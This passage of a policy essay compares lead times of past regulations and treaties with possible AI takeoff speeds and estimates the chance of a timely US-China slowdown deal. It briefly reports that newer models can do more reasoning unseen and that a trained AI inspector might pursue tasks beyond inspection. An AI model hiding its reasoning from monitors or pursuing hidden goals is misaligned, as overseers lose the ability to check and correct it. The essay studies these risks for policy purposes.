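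Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks that switch is less dangerous than it sounds, because a country that used it would bring down its own AI as well and could not easily cripple its rivals and carry on alone. Kokotajlo argues that having no deal is the greater danger to freedom, because a few executives or a president could end up controlling an army of superhuman AI systems. He says superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be very useful to a president who wants to become a dictator.

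These replies are convincing only if superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to Plan A without endorsing it, agrees that people who do not expect superintelligence should oppose the plan. Buterin is unsure and suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of the signs appeared, sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI developers have already crossed several supposed red lines.

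Plan A also has little on how the two governments would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how the governments would watch and threaten each other, but includes almost no decision procedures. Someone would have to decide when to raise the ceiling and which algorithms to ban. MIRI's draft does provide for an executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. With only two members, either could presumably block a decision. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by letting a large majority outvote the rest.

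### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Nobody had begun to negotiate an agreement as strict as either plan. In September, Singapore proposed a framework convention under the UN that would follow the approach of the ozone treaties. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel governments to do this.

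France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of the Paris Call also promise outside testing "where appropriate", but they have not agreed on common limits. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

The American position is the largest obstacle to anything stronger. President Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A verified deal with China could in principle be consistent with the first statement, since it would hold both countries back, but it is hard to reconcile with the second.

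Companies have come closer than governments to discussing actual limits. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common limits, based on Pachocki's text-prediction measure, that would rise only as safeguards improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Kaplan replied within days with Anthropic's own figures, but warned that developers could easily game the measure and would shift effort to reinforcement learning.

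The exchange resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but without inspectors. Two American companies could adopt a shared limit faster than two governments could sign a treaty. But neither company had committed to a number by early December, either could later back out, and a Chinese developer would not be bound by the limit.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that international institutions will fail if governments build them before political incentives have shifted. The IAEA's early history supports this view. The agency inspected nothing for about its first five years, and the Soviet Union fully supported its safeguards only once Soviet interests had changed. If the UN founded an AI agency in 2027 over American objections, the agency could likewise go through a takeoff with few or no inspections and without full American support.

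Scher and colleagues partly answer Leicht by arguing that leaders who suddenly want an agreement will need measures that are ready to use, as the chemical weapons negotiators had when the Cold War ended. Leicht's argument is therefore stronger against founding a new agency now than against developing the monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to get ready however much governments wanted a deal.

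## What separated fast responses from slow ones

The fastest response described so far took five weeks and the slowest took nearly 21 years. The table lists the responses from shortest lead time to longest. It omits the slowdown proposals because no government has adopted any of them.

| Response | Trigger | Decision | Entry into force | Operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 chips for China | Dec 2025: president's announcement | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 5 weeks |
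| First US chip rule | July 2022: review announced | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | 3 months |
| Nuclear accident notification treaty | Apr 1986: Chernobyl | Sept 1986 | Oct 1986 | Oct 1986 | 6 months |
| Financial Stability Board | Sept 2008: Lehman fails | Apr 2009 | Not a treaty | June 2009 | 9 months |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Nov 2022: ChatGPT | Sept 2023 | Voluntary | Sept 2023 | 10 months |
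| EU code of practice | Aug 2024: AI Act in force | July 2025 | Voluntary | Aug 2025 | 1 year |
| 2023 revision of chip rule | Nov 2022: altered Nvidia chip | Oct 2023 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 | 1 year |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: oversight board | Dec 2001: Enron | July 2002 | July 2002 | 2003 | About 1½ years |
| Seoul commitments | Nov 2022: ChatGPT | May 2024 | Voluntary | Feb 2025 | 2¼ years |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Nov 2022: ChatGPT | June 2024 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | 2¾ years |
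| Sarbanes-Oxley: audits of controls | Dec 2001: Enron | July 2002 | July 2002 | Nov 2004 | 3 years |
| Remote-access chip rule | Oct 2023: request for comments | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | Just over 3 years |
| California's SB 53 | Nov 2022: ChatGPT | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Just over 3 years |
| First EU standard for AI | May 2023: Commission's request | July 2026 | Voluntary | Oct 2026 | Nearly 3½ years |
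| Montreal Protocol | May 1985: ozone hole, or June 1974: first warning | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | July 1989 | 4 or 15 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nov 2022: ChatGPT | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 at the earliest | Just over 4 years |
| Illinois's AI audits | Nov 2022: ChatGPT | July 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2028 at the earliest | Just over 5 years |
| Basel III, first part | Sept 2008: Lehman fails | 2010 | Jan 2014 | 2014 to 2019 | 5 to 10 years |
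| Additional Protocol | 1991: Iraq's hidden programme | May 1997 | Dec 1997 in Australia, 2004 in the EU | From entry into force | 6 or 13 years |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Apr 2021: Commission's proposal | June 2024 | Aug 2024 | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 at the earliest | Over 6½ or 7 years |
| Dodd-Frank: ban on banks' own trading | Sept 2008: Lehman fails | July 2010 | July 2012 | July 2015 | Nearly 7 years |
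| Pandemic Agreement | Jan 2020: COVID-19 emergency | May 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | Nearly 7 years so far |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Dec 1953: "Atoms for Peace" | Oct 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 | 8 to 9 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Mar 1954: fallout from Bikini | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | Oct 1963 | 9½ years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dec 1961: UN resolution | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1972 or 1977 | 10 or 15 years |
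| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1984: attacks on Iran confirmed | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | June 1997 | 13 years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Apr 1986: Chernobyl | June 1994 | Oct 1996 | Apr 1999 | 13 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | May 1992: climate convention | 1997 | 2005 | 2008 | Nearly 16 years |
| Basel III, last part | Sept 2008: Lehman fails | Dec 2017 | Jan 2025 in the EU | Jan 2025 in the EU | 16 years |
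| Sarbanes-Oxley: inspections in China | Dec 2001: Enron | July 2002 | July 2002 | Sept 2022 | Nearly 21 years |
| AI diffusion rule | No single event | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | Never | None |

Seven responses took a year or less. Three were American chip rules, which one agency could issue alone, and three were legally non-binding arrangements. The seventh was the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, the only one of the ten treaties listed that took less than four years. The median lead time for those ten is roughly nine years, using the shorter figure where there are two. The median time from trigger to decision alone is between five and six years.

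### How long agreements usually take

Larger samples give shorter times, mainly because researchers measure between different start and end points. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) covers 168 agreements. Those made since 1945 took an average of 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature. That average excludes the time between a trigger and the first proposal, and everything after signing. The sample also spans a range of subjects and probably includes many agreements that required less of governments than an arms treaty does.

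Simonelli also found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, negotiations were longer on security matters but shorter on other subjects. A slowdown agreement would be a security matter, so a draft from the UN might take longer to negotiate than one from the US or China. However, the UN may tend to make the first proposal on security questions that governments find too difficult to raise themselves.

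Trade talks take about as long. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, found that 88 regional trade agreements took an average of 28 months from the announcement of talks to a deal. Their results imply that in any given month, unfinished talks were about half as likely to succeed if the countries came from different regions, and about a third less likely with each doubling of the number of countries. The first global trade round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, had been going for over ten years without a result when Moser and Rose wrote. The United States and China would be only two parties, but they are in different regions and would be negotiating something far more demanding than tariffs. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that trade agreements with more provisions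 take longer to negotiate and to ratify.

Giving an agreement an end date seems to speed up its negotiation. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or otherwise meant to be short. They argue that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Modest agreements may also be both easier to reach and more likely to have an end date, in which case adding one to an ambitious treaty would save less time. The fixed time limit that Finke recommends for an AI agreement might still shorten the talks somewhat.

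#### From signature to legal force

Governments still have to ratify a treaty after signing it. *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), reports that both countries ratify only half of bilateral investment treaties within two years. Almost a quarter of those signed were still not in force at the end of 2007. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011), the research behind these figures, shows how much ratification depends on domestic politics. All 15 of Japan's treaties had come into force, while Brazil had signed 14 and ratified none. Countries where a treaty needs more legislative approval took longer. In the United States, a treaty needs 67 Senate votes, and President Clinton could not get them for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty.

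Environmental treaties are no quicker. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) examined 61 of them and found that they took an average of 4.2 years to go from adoption to legal force in a European country. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years, and those on river and sea pollution took 5.2.

Even the two climate treaties took very different amounts of time to enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for richer countries, took more than seven years. The Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own targets, took less than eleven months, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

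Governments can also start applying an agreement before ratifying it. Korula describes how the signatories of a 1979 air pollution convention agreed to apply it provisionally, and held meetings and set up working groups before it took effect in 1983. The main agreement on world trade operated provisionally for more than forty years. An AI agreement could start this way too, provided each government trusted the others to comply before they were legally bound.

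### A forecast for the United States and China

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast how long it would take the United States and China to agree to limit AI training. The deal would ban training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned systems. Inspectors and monitoring mechanisms built into chips would check that both countries complied.

Guest starts counting from a "risk awareness moment", the point at which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible. Unlike a trigger, it need not lead governments to act. An accident, an influential speech or a gradual change of opinion could bring it about, and it can come at different times for officials and for the public. Guest thought it 90% likely that this deal would require such a moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries, and 60% likely that it would require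 one among the public. One worried government might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for agreeing.

To estimate the time from that moment to a signed agreement, Guest first averaged five groups of past agreements.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
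| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to legal force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

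The weighted average is 4.5 years. The safeguards agreements account for 1.9 of those years despite their weight of only 20%, and without them the average falls to about 3.3 years. Leaving them out could be justified because they are timed until they took legal force, while the others are timed only until signature. But they are also the only group made up entirely of inspection arrangements, which would be the hardest part of an AI deal. The five groups are not independent evidence, because the last is a subset of the fourth and the first American-Soviet arms treaty appears in both nuclear groups.

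Guest then adjusted the average to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would negotiate faster than the leaders in the historical examples. Language models might also help find compromises. But AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War.

The forecast is less convincing on what happens after signature. Guest gave a 70% chance that within six months the deal would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. Guest had not looked at how long inspectors usually take to start work, and assumed that governments would settle the details during the talks. None of the four inspection systems in the first table was operating six months after governments agreed on its text, although Australia's Additional Protocol came close, at about seven months. The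 IAEA needed more than five years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal verification mechanisms for chips, though less secure versions might be ready in months. If a deal relied on the ideal mechanisms and engineers had not already built them, leaders could sign it quickly but have no way to check compliance.

### Averages that leave out the failures

All these averages are too optimistic for someone about to start negotiating, because they include only agreements that governments reached. Suppose ten pairs of governments open talks. Four pairs reach agreement, after one, two, three and four years. Three pairs give up after five years, and the other three are still talking after ten. A researcher who looks only at the signed agreements would find an average of 2.5 years. But together the ten pairs spent 55 years talking, or nearly 14 years for each agreement.

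Real failure rates are not much better than in this example. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020) counts attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate trade and investment agreements since 1975. About half of the trade talks and a third of the investment talks failed, after a combined 1,137 months. Failures were more common when talks covered more issues or when a government changed hands. The United States and China began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 under George W. Bush, continued under Barack Obama and stopped in 2019 under Donald Trump. An average based only on successful negotiations leaves out these eleven years of talks between the two countries that matter most for AI.

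Korula's figures have the same problem. They exclude the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention because it had not entered into force within ten years. The first table in this section includes the unfinished Pandemic Agreement but omits the Baruch Plan and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty.

Guest dealt with part of this by separately forecasting whether serious talks would begin at all. He put the chance at about 40%, even if officials and the public in both countries had become alarmed and campaigners pushed hard for a deal. If four years is the median for the talks that do begin, the chance of a signed deal within four years of a risk awareness moment is about 20%. Even that may be too high, because the four-year figure comes from agreements that succeeded.

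### Explanations and their exceptions

Each of the usual explanations for a fast response fits some cases and fails in others.

| What is supposed to make a response fast | A case that fits | A case that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Officials already have the legal power | First chip rule: 3 months | Remote-access rule: same agency and powers, over 3 years |
| An institution already exists | Financial Stability Board, built on an older forum: 9 months | Last part of Basel III, from a committee founded in 1974: 16 years |
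| Experts have prepared a text | Sarbanes-Oxley audits, using criteria from 1992: 3 years | First EU standard for AI: nearly 3½ years, despite an international standard published in 2023 |
| Few parties have to agree | H200 rule, from one government: 5 weeks | Partial Test Ban Treaty, negotiated by three: 9½ years |
| There are no intrusive inspections | Montreal Protocol: 4 years from the ozone hole | Convention on Nuclear Safety: 13 years |
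| Industry loses little | AI companies' safety frameworks: 10 months | First chip rule, which cost chipmakers sales in China: 3 months |
| The duty is narrow | Nuclear accident notification treaty: 6 months | Dodd-Frank's ban on one kind of trading: nearly 7 years |
| There has been a shock | Sarbanes-Oxley oversight board: about 1½ years | Pandemic Agreement: unfinished after nearly 7 years |

The 31 cases in the table are too few and too closely related to show statistically which explanation matters most. Five of them, for example, are chip rules from a single agency. Comparing responses that had the same origin is more useful.

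Intrusive inspection was quick where the government could compel it and extremely slow where another government had to consent. Sarbanes-Oxley gives the clearest comparison. The oversight board it created was inspecting American audit firms within about a year and a half of Enron's failure, but waited nearly 21 years for full access in China. The partial test ban fits too. Three governments argued over foreign inspectors for years, then agreed on a text within ten days of dropping them.

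The number of parties matters less than how many of them can block a decision. Dozens of countries tightened the ozone limits in eight months because a large majority could bind the rest. The WHO's members have no such rule for their pandemic treaty and are still negotiating its annex. For the same reason, an existing institution doesn't always speed up a response. It can save governments the time it takes to hire staff and find a building, but if every member has to agree, they still have to negotiate until they do.

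Unfinished details cause delay too. The AI Act's high-risk duties were delayed by unfinished technical standards, while its duties for general-purpose models took effect without them. The text of Dodd-Frank's trading ban was narrow, but five agencies still had to decide which trades it covered. A text prepared in advance helps only if it supplies the details the new rule needs, and the international AI standard did not do this for the EU.

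Cost to industry explains less about the speed of a response than it first appears to. Companies had little chance to resist the first chip rule before it took effect, whereas banks had years to object to the last part of Basel III. Companies that stand to lose money can delay a rule if they have time to organise and someone with the power to change it will listen.

Shocks mostly speed up the decision. This fits Bennett's finding that governments in a crisis use whatever experts have already prepared. It also fits Chatham House's view that existing institutions and officials with authority to act help a response succeed. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's members already had guidelines on reporting accidents, but no comparable agreement on running reactors safely.

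### Fast decisions, slow starts and short lives

Responses that take about the same time overall can be slow at different stages. Countries took more than nine years to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which took effect two months later. The IAEA's founders agreed on its statute in under three years, but the agency then took more than five years to carry out its first inspection. A shock might have sped up agreement on the test ban, but the IAEA needed inspection rules and trained staff, which the Chemical Weapons Convention had ready when it took effect.

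Some of the fastest rules, such as the extension of the American trade blacklist, were also the first to disappear, because a single agency could withdraw them. Other fast responses have lasted for decades, and no single official could undo them. The treaty on nuclear accidents is forty years old, and the accounting oversight board still inspects auditors more than twenty years after Congress created it in eight months.

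An agreement to slow AI could also become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, which they can sustain as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, so a two-year agreement would break down about five months early. Limiting the supply of new chips should make it last longer.

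## Which actions fit into five to ten years

A measure has to start early enough to be working before the point of no return. The latest start follows from one subtraction:

latest start = point of no return − lead time

If a takeoff begins in January 2027 and the point of no return comes on its last day, that day is in January 2032 for a five-year takeoff and January 2037 for a ten-year one. The table subtracts the lead times of earlier cases from both dates. Lead times are measured from the event that prompts governments to act, so the "latest start" is the last date on which such an event could happen and still leave them enough time.

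| Response used as a guide | Lead time | Latest start, five-year takeoff | Latest start, ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US chip rule | 3 months | October 2031 | October 2036 |
| Nuclear accident notification treaty | 6 months | July 2031 | July 2036 |
| EU code of practice | 1 year | January 2031 | January 2036 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley audits of controls | 3 years | January 2029 | January 2034 |
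| First EU standard for AI | Nearly 3½ years | August 2028 | August 2033 |
| Montreal Protocol, from the ozone hole | 4 years | January 2028 | January 2033 |
| Illinois's AI audits | Just over 5 years | November 2026 | November 2031 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 8 to 9 years | 2023 or 2024 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 years | 2019 | 2024 |

By December 2026, it is already too late to start the measures in the last three rows for a five-year takeoff, unless the work began earlier, as it did in Illinois. The other dates are generous, because a measure that takes effect on the last day of the takeoff changes nothing. If auditors need two years of reports to spot a company's bad habits, audits on the Sarbanes-Oxley timetable would have to start by January 2027 rather than January 2029.

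### Sorting actions by lead time

Governments probably won't recognise a takeoff as soon as it begins. If they take two years to do so, a five-year takeoff leaves them three years to act, and a ten-year takeoff leaves eight.

Actions that take months fit either case. They include export rules under existing law, a duty to report accidents, company safety frameworks and reports on large training runs. Some ways of checking compliance with an international agreement are almost as quick to set up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work if the people hiding a project were loyal and good at lying.

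Actions that take one to three years fit a five-year takeoff only if little goes wrong. They include setting up a new regulator for an existing profession, auditing whether companies keep their promises, imposing basic legal duties on frontier developers, and developing some devices for monitoring chips. Scher and Thiergart give a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor to existing chips, and less than two years for a system that recognises training from measurements such as power use. Mass-producing the sensors could take months to years.

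A ten-year takeoff leaves time for actions that take three to six years, such as technical standards and adjustable international limits. In a five-year takeoff, these would arrive too late unless somebody had started on them before the alarm. New chips with better built-in security probably belong in this group too. Scher and Thiergart estimate that they would take two to five years, including the time to replace most existing chips.

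Treaties with intrusive inspections and new international agencies usually take longer than six years. The median for the treaties in the previous section was about nine years, so even in a ten-year takeoff, a typical treaty started from nothing two years in would not be finished before the takeoff ended. An AI treaty could well take longer. Dasdan scores AI governance as harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons or climate change, though the scores rest on judgement.

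### What has to begin beforehand

Some equipment takes years to develop, however badly governments want it. Scher and Thiergart list several examples besides the secure processors, including the data centre where inspectors would rerun developers' jobs. Each government would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain had hidden a back door in the chips, which might take years of joint work.

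A chip that can run AI models but not train them would let companies keep serving customers during a ban on training. Developing and testing such a chip would take at least two years, and mass production would take longer. A capable government might still find a way to train models on these chips, so they may be more useful for regulating companies than for policing a treaty.

The third example is security for model weights. Protecting them from theft by the most capable governments could take many years. A theft would be hard to undo because inspectors cannot monitor every copy of a stolen model.

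Other preparations are cheaper. Governments could start tracking the resale of advanced chips now, or offer universities and start-ups tax breaks to keep their chips in large data centres, so inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would have the most trouble getting in.

Some actions can also have an early deadline for political reasons. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AI surpasses people, are feasible only before AI greatly accelerates research. A plausible reason is that a country unsure whether it will win the AI race has an incentive to insure itself against losing. Once it is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from sharing power.

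### The chance of signing a treaty in time

Oliver Guest's forecast, described in the previous section, can be used to estimate roughly how long a deal between the United States and China would take. Guest expected a signed agreement about four years after a risk awareness moment, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. Because the interval runs from half the middle value to twice it, it fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Guest had roughly this shape in mind.

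In a bell curve, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42, and the formula is:

chance of a deal within *t* years = Φ(ln(*t*/4) ÷ 0.42)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If we again assume that recognition takes two years, then in a five-year takeoff *t* is 3, the value in brackets is about −0.68, and the chance of a signed deal is about 25%. In a ten-year takeoff, *t* is 8 and the chance is about 95%.

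Those figures apply only if serious talks begin, which Guest thought about 40% likely. Multiplying by 40% gives a 10% chance of a deal in time in the five-year case and 38% in the ten-year case.

Guest's 40% assumes that officials and the public in both countries are already alarmed, and that at least ten specialists work mainly on getting the agreement. Guest reached it by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. If there is only a 50% chance that officials and the public become alarmed within two years, and alarm after that would come too late, the results halve to 5% and 19%.

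The calculation also puts the point of no return at the very end of the takeoff. The next table moves it earlier.

| Point of no return | Five-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| End of takeoff | 10% | 38% |
| One year before the end | 2% | 36% |
| Two years before the end | Under 0.1% | 33% |
| Halfway through | Under 0.1% | 10% |

The smallest figures are too precise to believe because they come from the far end of a fitted curve, where one president's fear could matter more than any average. Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis and of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that severe threats can bring about relatively quick cooperation, even between rivals. But we can still safely conclude that a five-year takeoff leaves almost no room for delay.

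The calculation so far leaves out the time governments may need after signing to build the means of verification. The same table covers this case, because two years of building has the same effect as a point of no return two years earlier. If inspections took five years to start, as they did at the IAEA, only three of the eight years in a ten-year takeoff would remain for the talks, and the chance would fall from 38% to 10%.

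Earlier recognition helps far more in a short takeoff than in a long one. If the alarm comes on the first day, the chance of a deal rises from 10% to 28% in a five-year takeoff, but only from 38% to 39% in a ten-year takeoff. In a long takeoff, the main obstacle is that governments may never negotiate seriously, and extra years do little to change that.

A quick measure can also create time for a slower one. Suppose the alarm comes two years into a five-year takeoff, and a year later the leading developers adopt a cap that halves the speed of progress. The remaining two years become four, so negotiators have five years from the alarm instead of three. If the cap holds, the chance of a deal rises from 10% to 28%. Axios reports that Plan A counts governments' lack of time to work out policy among the problems a slowdown would ease.

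### Why the early years are worth more

Calendar years are a poor measure of how much AI changes. The table uses the earlier example, in which superintelligence is eight doublings away, but sets the whole takeoff at five years. It shows how many doublings have happened by each date.

| Time since takeoff began | Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | All doublings equally long | Each doubling 20% longer than the last |
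|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 years | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A government gains from acting early whether progress speeds up or slows down. If it speeds up, more than three of the eight doublings come in the final year. A regulator who needs a year to revise a rule can keep up at first but not at the end, so the most important rules have to be in place before then. If progress slows down, AI has already gone through more than half the doublings by the time governments become alarmed two years in, and the point of no return may come unusually early.

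MacAskill and Moorhouse use history to illustrate what governing is like when technology speeds up but people don't. They imagine the past century's events squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In another version, technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

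The thought experiment compresses a century of progress into a decade, though a particular takeoff may be faster or slower. It is most useful for showing which delays would matter. Parliaments have fixed sessions, courts have hearing dates, and officials can work only so many hours a day. A three-month consultation in 2027 would still take three months in 2031, when AI might change as much in that time as it previously did in a year.

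### Using AI to govern AI

Governments would also have better tools. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) predicts that AI will help with forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification. An AI negotiator could compare far more possible deals than a team of diplomats could. It could also use each side's confidential information without revealing it to the other.

An AI inspector might ease an old problem in arms control, which is that the access needed to detect violations can also expose secrets. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes trusted AI intermediaries that could examine sensitive material without disclosing it to the other party. It would be hard to get both sides to trust the same inspector. If an American company trained it, for example, Chinese officials would want to know whether it had learnt to do anything besides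 inspect.

How much time AI could save depends on what causes the delay. If AI had halved the time experts spent drafting the first EU standard for AI, the whole process would have taken a little over two years instead of nearly three and a half. For the Partial Test Ban Treaty, AI drafting would have saved a few days at most, because the long delay was over inspections.

Companies that oppose a rule could use the same tools. One might file thousands of detailed objections to a draft, or search for loopholes on the day officials publish it. AI would also speed up development of the technology officials are trying to govern. Suppose AI cuts the time to make a rule from three years to 18 months but makes AI research four times as fast. The rule would then arrive after six years' worth of progress at the old pace, instead of three.

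The order in which useful and dangerous abilities arrive therefore matters. Forethought argues that even a few months' difference could be important, and that people can develop helpful tools sooner. They could collect examples of good work to train AI on, or build tests of how well it negotiates. One organisation can do this alone, whereas holding back a dangerous ability often requires wide agreement. Institutions also have to be ready to use the tools. A foreign ministry that bans AI from its computers until a crisis will have no experience judging when to trust it.

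Scher and Thiergart suggest a more ambitious aid, which is to design AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The safeguard could therefore fail as AI systems become much more capable, which is when governments would need it most.

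Forethought also warns that better coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power. Tools that make promises more credible would also make threats more credible. Governments in a hurry might permanently commit themselves to choices they later regret.

### Would governments learn from early warnings?

Much of the hope for a slow takeoff depends on governments learning from small problems. A slow takeoff should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had missed them.

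The 2003 SARS epidemic had taught officials lessons about handling an outbreak, but they did not adapt them to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning while COVID-19 spread in China, and most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people called the virus "just like the flu". Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff would not go well unless institutions improved.

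Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in a reply to the post. He argued that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough if a takeoff gave them several years. He also expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI became more powerful, so researchers could study them in weaker systems and prevent the worst failures, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease. Shah had also argued that the pandemic posed unfamiliar problems, but he partly conceded the point when another commenter replied that governments had failed at simple, well-understood tasks.

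A third commenter thought the pandemic was a better model of a fast takeoff than of a slow one, because the virus appeared suddenly, while in a slow takeoff people would see AI doing important work for years. Krakovna partly agreed. She replied that the response in 2020 best matched a takeoff of months, while the poor preparation before 2020, despite many warnings, better matched a slow one. Familiarity could also make people complacent, since somebody with a harmless robot at home might find it harder to believe that a more advanced one could be dangerous.

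Shah's two months and Krakovna's pessimism apply to different kinds of action. During COVID-19, governments closed schools and borders within weeks, but their pandemic treaty is still unfinished. This suggests that they could respond fairly well with an emergency order to stop a training run but would struggle to set up an inspection system.

Repetition seems to have helped governments react faster, though not always with better measures. According to a later note under Krakovna's post, governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. But Canada and Britain introduced travel bans when Omicron was already spreading at home, although officials knew that such bans would not work by then.

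The disagreement is now largely about whether weak AI systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. If they do, the incidents of 2026 are useful practice for later ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models can do more of their reasoning unseen, which is a reason for doubt because a method that catches today's failures may miss later ones.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

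The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

As a rough estimate from the treaty example, if governments spend one more year gathering evidence before they start, the chance of a deal in time falls by about eight percentage points in a five-year takeoff and by less than two in a ten-year one. Governments will not know which of the two they are in. If both are equally likely, the average reduction is about five points, half of the roughly ten percent chance they would have had in the five-year case without the delay. Waiting is justified only if they would learn a great deal in that year.

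Some early rules produce the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers widely agree, asks policymakers to increase transparency and reporting by frontier developers so that researchers can study the risks. This makes reporting rules a sensible first step. Officials who already have the power can introduce them in months, and governments can easily repeal them if the danger proves small.

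#### Powers held in reserve

A legislature can also pass a law before it needs one and let officials decide when to use it. The American export law of 2018 worked this way, so the first chip rule took only three months. In the first section's invented example, a new agency refused its first licence four years after an attack on hospitals. If the law and trained staff had already been in place, the agency might have acted within weeks of the attack.

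The drawbacks are that the agency would have little to do for years and that a future government could abuse the power. Legislators could limit abuse by stating which findings allow officials to use the power and by requiring a vote to continue it after, say, six months.

#### Automatic thresholds

An "if-then" commitment goes further by setting the response in advance, as companies' safety frameworks do for dangerous capabilities. Nobody then has to win a political argument about how to respond when the condition is met and the company may have billions of dollars at stake.

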